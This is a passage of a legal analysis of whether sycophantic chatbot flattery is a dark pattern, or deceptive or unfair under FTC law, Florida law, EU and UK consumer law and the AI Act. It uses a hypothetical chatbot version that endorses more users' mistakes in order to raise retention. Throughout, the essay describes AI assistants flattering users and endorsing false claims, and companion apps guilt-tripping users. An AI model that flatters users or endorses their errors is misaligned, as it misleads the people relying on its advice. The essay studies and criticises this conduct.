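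In an interview for 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots*, Luria argued that the commercial incentives that produced dark patterns on social media have not changed, so the patterns have returned in new forms. A chatbot picks up users' values in conversation and mirrors them back, whereas a social network showed people an echo chamber.

European campaigners define manipulation in a way that fits flattery even better. Domínguez de Olazábal and Penfrat (2026), in *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, set out the position of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned update of EU consumer law. They count system-wide design choices as manipulative if those choices exploit mental shortcuts or unequal information and are likely to influence decisions against a person's interests. They write that manipulation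 "is produced through design logic, not through isolated features". They want the law to presume that addictive design is unfair when it removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling, and to make companies prove that their designs are fair. Their examples are social media, marketplaces, streaming and mobile games, but a chatbot tuned on its users' approval would easily fit the definition. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, also trace manipulative and addictive designs to business models that depend on engagement.

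Hiniker, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a separate class of "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for technology that behaves like a person. Zinke-Wehlmann (2026) argues that dark-pattern research needs new dimensions for systems that converse and adapt, but that such systems could also counteract manipulation. This last point is fair for flattery in particular, since the training methods that make a chatbot flatter users can also make it more candid.

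None of this settles the legal question. Joshi and colleagues describe the effects of their patterns on users as hypothetical, and they built the list from earlier literature, so flattery's place on it shows that flattery resembles a dark pattern, not that it harms users. They also say that legal definitions are narrower, because the law has mostly dealt with practices that induce people to part with money, data or something else of value. Their examples of patterns that companies should avoid entirely include chatbots that play on a user's guilt, but not flattery. For flattery, they recommend independent benchmarks with published scores.

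### Four objections

Dark-pattern law has always dealt with words, including confusing double negatives and fake deadlines, and in a chatbot the conversation is how people operate the product. This weakens the argument a company's lawyers would probably make first, that the "interface" is only the text box and the buttons around it, while what the chatbot writes is content, like the text of a newspaper article. A stronger objection is that a company writes the words on a cancellation page and can read them before anyone else does, whereas nobody at the company has read a given piece of praise. The company does choose how often the model flatters, but to show that, an enforcer would need a sample of conversations where the FTC could once have relied on a screenshot. A court that took "user interface" in its ordinary sense might still accept the interface argument, and in California that argument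 could succeed on the wording alone.

The objection that no single choice is steered seems to me the most serious. In an ordinary dark pattern, the choice that hurts the customer also makes the company money. Somebody who fails to cancel Prime loses the subscription fee, and Amazon receives it. With flattery, these are different choices. If the café owner believes the chatbot and opens with 50 customers a day, she earns $250 against fixed costs of $400 and loses $150 every day, but the chatbot's maker gets none of that money. The maker gains when she enjoys the conversation and comes back the next day, which may do her no harm.

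One answer is that returning and renewing are also choices, and that a customer who keeps paying for an adviser because she wrongly thinks its advice is sound is buying on false information. The same purchase then harms her and profits the company. This argument requires evidence that flattery led her to overrate the product. The experiments give some support, since Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering answers as better and trusted the chatbot more. Another answer is to rely on the words "autonomy" and "decisionmaking" in California's definition, which don't require a particular transaction. A court would then have to decide how much worse someone's thinking must become before the effect is "substantial", and the cases so far offer little guidance.

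Users often want flattery, or at least choose it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, more than half of users chose the flattering chatbot over two others. By contrast, people who say goodbye to a companion app have already shown that they want to leave when it responds with a guilt-inducing plea. Joshi and colleagues concede that users may welcome some of the patterns on their list, given the right safeguards. Defenders could also compare flattery to a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein, quoted by ACM, describe nudges as steering people while letting them "go their own way".

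But wanting praise differs from wanting false praise. Someone who asks whether a business plan works usually enjoys hearing "yes" because she thinks it's true, and some users in the online discussions described earlier lost heart when they found out it wasn't. A reasonable test is whether the user would still want the answer if she knew how the chatbot had arrived at it. Someone who switches on a clearly explained cheerleader mode passes that test, and it would be odd to call the mode a dark pattern. For simulated emotion and role-play, Joshi and colleagues similarly recommend settings that users can understand and change. The test doesn't help much with the lonely user who knows the praise is empty and wants it anyway, and I doubt consumer law should try to stop him.

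Another worry is that "dark pattern" will come to mean any design somebody dislikes. Dickinson points to a 2020 study by Di Geronimo and colleagues, who found dark patterns in 95% of 240 popular apps, with an average of seven per app. They counted any design that seemed to benefit the system instead of the user. Dickinson says this is a poor test for free apps, which make money from advertising and data, and that it includes many designs that are merely annoying. In a 2019 study, Mathur and colleagues used a tighter method to search 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns, with deceptive practices on 183 of the sites (under 2%).

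The chatbot taxonomy has the same weakness in places. Its 37 patterns include cute avatars and hallucinations, which are confident-sounding errors in a language model's output. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and Claude about furniture, both chatbots responded with questions about the room's dimensions. The report lists this as an example of prying for personal data, though it acknowledges that such questions can be helpful. If a regulator relied on the label alone, a company could argue that nearly everything is a dark pattern and so the label proves nothing.

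A narrower definition would answer most of this objection. Flattery might count as a dark pattern only where the model gives a worse answer than it would have given to a neutral question, the user hasn't asked for indulgence, and the company benefits from the worse answer. This excludes warmth, tact and honest mistakes, but also much of what people complain about, such as gushing over a poem.

Dickinson would go further and avoid the label where possible. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to become outdated quickly and favour large incumbents, and that general law can usually handle new technology because "fraud is still fraud". If he is right, whether flattery misleads or injures people matters more than whether it is a dark pattern. The label would then decide a case only under statutes that use it, such as California's, and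 elsewhere would mainly help enforcers identify practices to investigate.

### Version B under the definitions

In the two-version example, the company released B because more of its users came back each day. Dickinson describes how ordinary product testing can create a dark pattern by accident. If a designer swapped the "yes" and "no" buttons on a mailing-list sign-up form, more people would sign up, and a team that measured only sign-ups would call the new form a success. B could have won its test similarly, by telling people what they wanted to hear.

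If dark patterns require intent, the answer depends on how B came about. The disputed case is the one in which staff saw the extra flattery and kept it because it brought more visits. Nguyen quotes an FTC allegation that Amazon and its leaders similarly "slowed, avoided, and even undid" design changes because the changes would reduce enrolment in Prime.

Under the FTC staff's description, the additional people who return each day are making a choice they would not otherwise have made, and B's additional endorsements of mistaken claims are a plausible source of harm. The company's test does not show that B's flattery would "trick or manipulate" people into returning, because it cannot separate the effect of the false agreement from that of B's other attractions. An enforcer would want a further test using a version of B without the flattery but otherwise unchanged.

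California's definition doesn't require intent, but it leaves open what counts as a substantial effect. A one-percentage-point rise in return visits sounds small, while endorsing 30% of mistaken claims instead of 20% is a 50% increase, which sounds large. EDRi's definition would easily cover B under all three histories, and could well cover A too, since A already endorses 20% of mistaken claims. A definition that broad would leave companies unsure what is allowed, unless the rule set a tolerable level or compared a product with what its maker could reasonably have released.

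B becomes a much easier case if the company ties the flattery to a decision. Suppose that after a run of undeserved praise, B tells users that their ideas are too good to lose and asks permission to keep all their conversations for training. The screen is symmetrical, with "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size that each take one click. Suppose also that 60% of B's users agree, compared with 50% of A's users, who see the same request with no praise before it. If users were assigned at random and the two versions were otherwise alike, the company's own test would have measured how much the flattery changed the rate of consent. California's agency could then argue that the consent is invalid, but it would have to persuade a court that the conversation leading up to the buttons is part of the interface.

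## Is flattery deceptive or unfair under US consumer law?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main federal consumer statute, prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. It doesn't mention dark patterns, so in most American cases that label matters less than whether a practice is unfair or deceptive, and the FTC can prove one without the other. A practice is deceptive if it misleads people about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it does them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Every state also has its own consumer protection act, and some go further.

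### The test for deception

The FTC still judges deception using a policy statement it issued in 1983. It must show that something the company said, left out or did would probably mislead consumers who were behaving sensibly in their situation. The misleading point must also be material, meaning it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The campaign group Free Press (2026) points out that the agency need not show that the claim deceived any particular customer or that the company meant to deceive anyone.

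Deception cases are easiest when the company has advertised a number. Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, claimed 98% accuracy. According to Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*, the tool was only about 53% accurate in tests on non-academic writing. If the company in the two-version example advertised that its assistant endorses fewer than 5% of users' mistakes, that claim would be deceptive in the same way for version B, which endorses 30%.

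Claims can also mislead by implication. Kraft advertised that it made each cheese slice from five ounces of milk. This was true, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied that the slices kept all the calcium, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld that finding, although the agency had relied on its own reading of the advertisements rather than a survey. When an implied claim is less obvious, the FTC needs evidence of what consumers understood. It generally ignores puffery, the vague boasting that ordinary people don't take literally.

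### What the maker of an assistant promises

The slogans that the FTC has collected from AI companies are mostly vague. They include "Meet your thinking partner", "Like an expert in your pocket" and, for xAI's chatbot Grok, "truth-seeking AI companion". Sayyed (2026), who was the FTC's policy director from 2018 to 2021, calls such slogans puffery in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) agree in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a think tank's submission. They note that a 1922 encyclopedia promised "scholarly impartiality", and argue that the FTC could not have enforced even that promise.

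One of the lines they dismiss is more useful for a case about flattery. Anthropic has written that talking to its chatbot, Claude, should be like talking to a "brilliant friend" who will "speak frankly to a person about their situation". "Brilliant" is puffery, but researchers can test whether a chatbot speaks frankly. Because the statement describes what conversations "should" be like, it would be most clearly false if a company wrote it while training its model to agree with users.

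OpenAI's commitment not to optimise answers for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" is more specific. Suppose the company in the two-version example had published a similar commitment and then released B because it brought more return visits. The FTC could accuse it of misrepresenting its purposes, without having to define "truth-seeking". The company might argue that the commitment was not material because hardly any customers read such documents. That is a fair objection, but the FTC has often brought deception cases over privacy policies, which few customers read either.

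Companies also warn users about errors. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) lists warnings from six providers, including OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%" and Anthropic's instruction to confirm answers independently. ICLE concludes that a reasonable consumer would not expect perfect accuracy. That seems right, but users can't tell from a warning that answers may be wrong whether the errors tend to flatter them. Someone who buys bathroom scales knows they may be slightly inaccurate, but would still feel cheated to learn that the maker had set them to read low because customers like the result.

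Expectations also depend on the product, as ACT, a trade association of app developers, argues. A company that sells an app as a cheerleader does not promise candour, and the app's users have less reason to expect it. The same undeserved praise could therefore be part of a deceptive practice in a business-planning tool but not in a cheerleader app.

### The FTC's proposal on steering

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued in July 2026, sets out a broader theory of what AI companies promise. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to explain how the FTC Act applies to state laws that require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments (FTC, 2026), and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a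 proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. Even a final version would not bind the courts. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally "the least binding form of guidance" from an agency.

The FTC argues that AI companies have told the public, in words and by implication, that they aim for "the best output possible" within the limits of their technology and resources. Consumers have come to rely on this, so a company that steers answers towards some other goal is likely to deceive them unless it makes that goal clear. The FTC's argument applies whatever the company's motive, including profit.

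The FTC wrote the proposal with politics in mind. Its examples include a model trained to correct "historical injustices" and one that puts "equity" ahead of accuracy to avoid liability under a Colorado law. But the reasoning doesn't depend on ideology. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, summarises the theory as covering undisclosed "ideological or other objectives", and few users would guess from an answer about their café that one objective was higher retention. Sayyed, who thinks the FTC's examples all lean one way, wants the agency to apply the principle to any undisclosed objective if evidence shows that consumers expected something else. His version would cover flattery more clearly than the FTC's does.

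In one respect, flattery is a better example of the theory than the FTC's own example. Szóka and colleagues argue that developers make editorial choices they believe will lead to better answers. That may well be true of a developer who changes a model's answers about history. It is much harder to argue this about a company that knows its model gives 50 customers as enough when the right figure is 80, and keeps the model because users come back.

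Szóka and colleagues also accept that a chatbot's advice about products may be deceptive if it rests on a hidden financial interest, as with unlabelled advertisements in search results. The company behind version B has a hidden financial interest too, although it profits when users come back rather than when they act on the advice.

The FTC excuses hallucinations because they result from technical limits and not from a decision to pursue a different goal. It asks whether a company deliberately built its system to give "a worse output in service of another objective", in a passage quoted by the law firm ZwillGen in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026). The company could ask for the same treatment if version B's flattery was an unplanned by-product of the raters' preferences, but not if managers asked for more agreement to bring people back. The disputed case is again the company whose staff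 saw the 30% and released B anyway. That company would say that it chose B for its popularity and merely tolerated the flattery. But it had version A ready to release, so it can't blame the extra ten points on the limits of the technology.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and the attorneys general of 19 other states and the District of Columbia oppose the proposal, but they agree that AI companies can be liable for what they say publicly about their models. They also warn against excusing all hallucinations, because developers may eventually be able to prevent them, and the errors would then reflect a design choice. Flattery could also come to reflect a design choice as companies learn to measure and reduce it.

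The excuse for unintended errors matters mainly to the FTC's new theory. If a company advertises its chatbot's answers as frank but they are flattering, an ordinary deception case doesn't require proof that anyone planned the flattery.

### Would disclosure cure the problem?

A company can avoid liability under the proposal by disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users request and expect. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes the FTC as saying that the company would have to "make clear" that its priorities differ from those its customers would expect. The notice must be "persistent and prominent", so a clause in the terms of service would not be enough.

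For version B, an honest notice might be, "This assistant agrees with you more than the facts justify, because people who hear agreement come back more often." Few companies would want to display that, so a disclosure rule might reduce flattery because removing it would be less embarrassing than admitting it. Free speech law determines whether the government may require such a notice.

Displaying the notice would probably defeat a deception claim, but users could still suffer harm. A general warning doesn't identify which answers are inflated, so the café owner still doesn't know whether 50 is right. Conlon and Schwardmann think people who expect flattery discount it, but a warning did not fully protect the simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model.

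### Disputes over "accurate" and "material"

Many critics of the proposal say that "accurate" has no clear meaning for a chatbot. ZwillGen asked three leading models to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King, but one chose Albert Einstein for the remaining place and the others chose Henry Ford. None of the lists is wrong. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), three digital rights groups add that developers cannot produce a useful model without preference training or something like it. Every such method builds in human choices, so there is no neutral model against which to measure distortion.

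This is a strong objection to policing a model's politics, but it is weaker against flattery, because an enforcer can compare the model's answers with each other. It could ask the café question neutrally, then ask again with the user's guess of 50 included. If the answer changes from 80 to 50, the user's guess has changed the model's arithmetic, and the FTC could object to that without adopting an official view of history. The same method would show whether Henry Ford rises up the list once a user mentions admiring him, but the FTC would struggle to call the new list false. The 1983 statement generally excludes subjective claims and correctly stated opinions, as Sayyed notes, so a deception case over excessive praise for a poem would probably fail.

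ZwillGen asks whether a developer that trains a model to resist the drift towards flattery has overridden its users' objectives or prevented inaccuracy. The answer depends on what the user was trying to do. The FTC treats truth as an implicit aim of many requests. Someone who asks whether a business will break even surely wants an accurate answer, but someone who asks for a pep talk before opening day may not.

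Materiality is a harder problem for an enforcer. The FTC says that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. Szóka and colleagues trace this figure to an Anthropic report in which 8.7% of Claude's users checked the facts that mattered, and object that the rest may have been busy or lazy. Sayyed argues, more basically, that relying on a product is different from believing something about what its maker trained it to do. The FTC itself once required evidence of what consumers believed. In 1976 it dismissed a complaint about unmarked souvenirs sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers believed they were native handiwork.

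A company could also argue that flattery doesn't put customers off. More of B's users came back, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment people were more likely to choose a flattering chatbot than either alternative. But nobody had told the participants which chatbot was flattering them. An enforcer could run a survey that describes A and B truthfully and asks which one people would use, or pay for, to check a business plan. If most still chose B, the case for materiality would be weak.

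The 1983 statement does help the enforcer, because the FTC presumes that claims about a product's central characteristics, such as its performance, are material. An honest assessment is arguably central to what an adviser sells. Sayyed replies that this presumption doesn't extend to every implied claim. He also cites the FTC's practice of carefully considering whether to act against cheap, frequently bought products that people can easily judge, because dissatisfied buyers will go elsewhere. Chatbots are cheap and people use them often, but the café owner asked about her break-even point because she could not judge the answer herself.

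### The test for unfairness

An unfairness case doesn't require a misleading claim, so the FTC could bring one against a company that has promised nothing about candour. The test for unfairness comes from the FTC's 1980 policy statement, which Congress wrote into the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. It may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis of its case. In its 2026 proposal, the FTC took no position on whether steering is also unfair.

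Under the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health or safety can also qualify. Emotional effects and other "more subjective types of harm" are not usually enough. For example, the FTC wrote that it would not ban an advertisement merely because the ad offended some viewers' tastes. In a footnote, it said emotional effects might count in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, and cited debt collectors who harass people with late-night telephone calls.

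A small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial injury. The privacy group EPIC cites a 1985 appeals court decision for this rule in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). For example, the pest-control company Orkin promised customers a fixed annual fee for as long as they owned their homes, then raised the fee on about 207,000 contracts and collected more than $7 million extra, or roughly $34 a contract. In 1988, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increases were unfair.

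In May 2023, FTC lawyer Michael Atleson discussed how these ideas might apply to chatbots in a staff post, *The Luring Test*. He warned that people may trust a chatbot because it seems impartial or human, and that companies could exploit this "unearned human trust". In his view, manipulation could be unfair or deceptive if it led people to act against their own goals. His main concern was chatbots that steer people towards purchases, and he did not offer a rule on flattery. WIRED reported in March 2025 that the FTC had removed more than 300 business-guidance posts from the Biden years, including this one. The post was never binding, so removing it did not change the law, but companies and courts can no longer treat it as the agency's current view.

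### Is version B unfair?

Financial loss is the easiest injury to measure. Suppose each of B's million users tells it one mistaken claim about money every month, and B endorses 100,000 more of these claims than A would. If one in a hundred of the extra endorsements leads to a loss, and the average loss is $50, B's users lose an extra $50,000 a month. That averages five cents per user, but a few people would lose far more than $50. For example, the café owner who opens with 50 customers a day loses $4,500 in 30 days.

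The FTC would argue that this is a small harm to many people, which the courts recognise. The company would answer that Orkin's overcharges were recorded in Orkin's own accounts, whereas the FTC would have to infer B's losses from a chain of assumptions. It could also argue that the café owner made the final decision, but that argument is not always decisive. In a 2015 case about the hotel company Wyndham's data security, an appeals court held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if it isn't the most direct cause.

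The 1980 statement mostly leaves out subjective harms, such as the slightly lower satisfaction with their social lives that Ibrahim and colleagues found among flattered users. A chatbot that writes affirmations celebrating hunger for someone with an eating disorder is different, because it creates a health risk. An enforcer would need evidence that B gives such answers more often than A, and the test on mistaken claims doesn't provide it.

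The company can argue that users can reasonably avoid the harm because nobody has to use B, switching to a rival chatbot is easy, and users can request blunt criticism or check the arithmetic themselves. ICLE and TechFreedom both emphasise how easily people can compare answers and switch. The reply is that people can avoid a harm only if they have some reason to expect it. The company assigned users to B at random without telling them, and a false "yes" looks just like a true one. Comparing chatbots may not help either, since a second flattering chatbot will appear to confirm the first. Sayyed, although sceptical of an unfairness case over a chatbot's ideology, accepts that alternatives are not enough if a practice is undisclosed and hard to detect. A prominent, well-explained setting for candid answers would strengthen the company's argument more than a warning would.

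The company's best argument is that the flattering chatbot benefits users. People enjoy it and return to it, and some feel supported by it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, even an assistant that leaned towards the user's side improved accuracy compared with deciding alone. A court might also consider the remedy's drawbacks, because a company that trains hard against agreement could end up with a model that contradicts people who are right.

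The comparison between benefit and harm depends heavily on how much each visit is worth. B brings 10,000 more visits a day, or 300,000 in 30 days. If each extra visit is worth ten cents to the user, the benefit is $30,000 a month, which is less than the $50,000 of harm. At twenty cents, the benefit is $60,000, and B passes. An enforcer would object to counting all of these visits as benefits, since some people return only because they wrongly believe the advice is good.

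The FTC could improve its chances by challenging only B's extra endorsement of mistaken claims, rather than the release of B as a whole. B's jokes and speed would count in the company's favour in the broader case, but most of those benefits wouldn't count in the narrower one, because the company could keep them without the false agreement. Cheng and colleagues' results support this, since a warmer tone made no detectable difference to how far flattery swayed people. The FTC would still need evidence that the company could remove the false agreement and keep the benefits at a reasonable cost. ICLE objects more fundamentally that an unfairness case over inaccurate answers treats speech itself as the injury, which is a matter for free speech law.

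On the evidence so far, an unfairness case over ordinary flattery of ordinary users would be hard to win. The case would be stronger against a product that people use for financial or medical decisions, if the company's own tests showed how often the product endorsed dangerous mistakes.

### How state law can go further

Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act prohibits unconscionable practices as well as deceptive and unfair ones. In 2003, the Florida Supreme Court held that a practice is unfair if it goes against established public policy and is also "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". This wording derives from criteria the FTC published in 1964 while regulating cigarette advertising. The FTC stopped treating immorality as an independent ground in 1980, but several states, including Massachusetts and Connecticut, kept versions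 of the old test.

Because the formula uses the word "or", a Florida enforcer could argue that a practice is unscrupulous without proving that consumers lost a substantial amount. The formula also does not require proof that consumers could not have avoided the harm or that the benefits were too small. The enforcer would still need to identify an established public policy, perhaps the general policy against misleading consumers. "Unscrupulous" is a natural word for the company's decision if its staff saw that B endorsed more of its users' mistakes and kept it for the extra visits, but a strange one if nobody had noticed the flattery. So what the company knew could matter a good deal, even though the Florida act has no general requirement of intent.

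Not all Florida courts read the act so broadly. Under the act, they must give great weight to the FTC's and the federal courts' interpretations, and in 2014 a Florida appeals court used the three-part federal test in a case against Porsche. A company defending B would rely on that decision, and if the court followed it, the arguments about injury, avoidability and benefits would all apply again.

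The act doesn't define "unconscionable". In Florida contract law, the term requires both an unfair bargaining process and grossly one-sided terms. B's users had no say in which version they received and didn't know there were two, which helps show an unfair process. Grossly one-sided terms are difficult to show if the service is free and most people like it. The claim would be much stronger if a companion chatbot flattered a lonely customer into buying an expensive subscription.

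The Florida act also excludes claims for personal injury or death. A family that blames a chatbot's flattery for a suicide would therefore have to seek damages for the death under another law, such as negligence or product liability. The act is better suited to claims by customers who paid for honest advice but got a chatbot that agreed with them instead.

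## Would European consumer law or the EU AI Act prohibit it?

In the European Union, a case against a flattering chatbot could rest on a general consumer statute from 2005 or on the AI Act of 2024, which bans some manipulative AI systems. Neither law mentions flattery. The consumer statute doesn't require proof of serious harm, but it deals with people's decisions about the product itself. The AI Act covers any kind of decision, provided it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

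### What the consumer directive covers

The relevant consumer law is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which each member state has written into national law. Its rules cover anything a trader does that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, before, during or after the sale. How a chatbot answers users is plausibly part of supplying it, so a company could break the rules without advertising anything. The EU is reviewing these rules ahead of a planned Digital Fairness Act.

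The directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade, business or profession. The café owner may not qualify when she asks about her break-even point, because the question concerns her business. A man saving for a €12,000 family car does qualify. Suppose he saves €300 a month and tells the chatbot he will have the money in three years. He will need 40 months, but version B is more likely than version A to confirm his estimate.

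Lawyers apply the directive's most specific rules first, starting with a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The original list had 31 entries, and later amendments added more, but none concerns flattery. One entry prohibits false claims that a product can cure an illness, which might apply to a chatbot sold as a cure for depression. Another prohibits telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. Some companion apps similarly make users feel guilty for saying goodbye, but a chatbot has no livelihood. Only an amendment to the directive can extend the list, so an enforcer would have to challenge flattery under the general rules.

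### Why it matters that returning is a decision

A practice that isn't on the blacklist is unfair only if it leads the average consumer, or probably would lead him, to make a "transactional decision" he would not have made without it. The directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right. In a 2013 case about a shop promotion, the EU's Court of Justice added decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering the shop. The European Commission (2021) went further in its guidance on the directive and counted continuing to use a service as a transactional decision.

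This reading helps answer the objection that the choice harming the user isn't the one that earns the company money. If coming back the next day is a transactional decision, an enforcer doesn't need to find a purchase, and the company has already measured in its own test how often people make that decision. On a narrower reading, the maker of a free chatbot could argue that its users never make a transactional decision.

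A court doesn't have to follow the guidance. It might accept that renewing a subscription is a decision to keep a product, but doubt that opening an app for the fifth time in a day is one. Esposito and Ferreira support the broad reading in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* (2024), citing longer and more frequent use of a platform as an example.

### Is flattery misleading?

A trader misleads consumers by giving them false information or otherwise deceiving them, even with accurate facts. But the deception must concern a subject the directive lists, such as the product's main characteristics, its fitness for purpose, the results to expect from it or the trader's motives. "Three years is right" is false, but it concerns the man's savings rather than the chatbot. An enforcer would have a stronger argument that the company misled him about what kind of adviser he was using.

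That would be easiest if the company had sold B as an honest adviser. Courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims, and can treat a claim as false if the evidence is inadequate. A company that claimed B corrects users' mistakes would then have to show how often B does so, but B endorses 30% of them.

The directive also covers broken promises in codes of conduct, if the company has told consumers that it is bound by the code and the promise is firm and verifiable. It is uncertain whether a developer's rulebook for its own models counts as a code. If it does, a rule that the factual part of an answer must not change with the user's phrasing would be fairly easy to verify, but a promise not to pursue "non-beneficial" time on the site would be harder.

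If the company has promised nothing, an enforcer could argue that it should have disclosed why it chose B. A trader may not omit information that the average consumer needs for an informed transactional decision, or hide the commercial intent behind a practice when the context doesn't reveal it. The company could reply that it chose B for its popularity and had no separate commercial intent to disclose. That reply is more believable if nobody at the company had noticed the flattery.

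### Is it undue influence?

An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision.

Esposito and Ferreira argue that addictive design on social media is undue influence. They describe platforms that draw people in with notifications, reward them unpredictably with likes and remove natural stopping points through endless feeds, using each user's data to tailor all of these features. They think users who understood the design would still find it hard to resist, so misleading people isn't the main problem. They also argue that the design affects the average consumer as well as unusually vulnerable ones, because it exploits habits of mind that everyone has.

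A chatbot that remembers its users and adjusts to them has some of the same power. However, Esposito and Ferreira's argument depends on features such as unpredictable rewards, which an agreeable answer need not have. It is also odd to describe agreeing with someone as pressure. And informing users may work better against flattery than Esposito and Ferreira think it does against endless feeds, since Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect flattery discount it.

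They acknowledge that their argument also has an evidence problem. They cite a review of studies on social media in which roughly 10–15% of teenagers were worse off, a similar share were better off, and most saw little or no effect. They say lawyers have no settled method for turning such findings into a conclusion about the average consumer.

Undue influence is more plausible when a company uses flattery to sell to someone in distress. One factor courts consider is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Suppose a widow tells a companion chatbot about her husband's death. The chatbot spends a week telling her that nobody else understands her so well, then offers her an expensive annual plan. The company would argue that it wasn't "aware" of her loss because no employee had read the conversation. Esposito and Ferreira reject the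 view that a trader must intend to exploit the consumer's situation. They also point out that the Court of Justice has considered factors outside the directive's list, such as conduct that "confuses" a consumer's thinking.

### The general clause

A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive can still be unfair if it meets two conditions. First, it must fall short of professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field. Second, it must materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour with regard to the product, or be likely to. A practice materially distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

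Professional diligence depends partly on what other companies do. OpenAI promised in 2025 to test its models for sycophancy before each launch. One company's promise doesn't set an industry standard, but if most large developers measure flattery, a company that doesn't will find it harder to show that it took proper care. The clause could therefore apply even to a company that never noticed B's flattery, though a company whose staff saw the 30% and released B anyway would be in a worse position.

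Distortion is harder to establish. The man's decision to return is still informed if he comes back because B is funny, but not if he comes back because he wrongly thinks B checks his sums. To tell which reason applies, an enforcer would again need a version of B that is identical except for the flattery.

### The average and the vulnerable consumer

The average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average, so a court must judge how a reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect person would typically react. On an average day, version B brings back 41 of every 100 users, compared with 40 for version A. Neither the extra user nor the fact that most users behaved as they would have with A is enough to decide the case. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even the average consumer's decisions, which helps an enforcer argue that sensible people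 also trust an adviser more when it agrees with them.

A court instead takes the perspective of an average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The group must be clearly identifiable and particularly vulnerable because of age, mental or physical infirmity, or credulity. An enforcer might use this standard for teenagers, or for users whose mental illness makes them less able to question a chatbot that endorses their beliefs. According to the law firm Wiggin (2022), the 2021 guidance describes vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", which could extend the standard to a normally careful person going through a divorce.

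Authorities can obtain an order to stop an unfair practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was negligent or meant to do wrong. This makes such a case considerably easier to bring than a US unfairness case, where the FTC would have to estimate B's losses and weigh them against its benefits. Fines vary by country, but in major cross-border cases handled jointly by several national authorities, national law must allow fines of at least 4% of turnover, or €2 million where turnover is unknown, as legalblog.ie's *Unfair Practices [EU]* explains.

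### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the directive's structure after leaving the EU. In April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the UK regulations that had implemented the directive. The regulator is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose *Unfair commercial practices guidance* covers the same basic concepts, including traders, transactional decisions and banned practices.

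Two differences in substance could matter for flattery. The Act expressly recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, which could include bereavement or loneliness. It also treats the omission of material information from an invitation to purchase, such as a sign-up page with a price, as unfair whether or not it changes anyone's decision. If B's readiness to agree counts as one of its main characteristics, an enforcer could base a case solely on its omission from the sign-up page.

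The larger change is in enforcement. The CMA previously had to take a company to court, but it can now decide for itself that a company has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit particular vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the provisions on fines since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Amendments announced in June 2026 added a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). That ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview still lists the two older bans among nine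 prohibited practices.

The fullest official interpretation of the AI Act's bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which it approved in draft that February. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and they advise authorities to read the bans narrowly because the fines are high.

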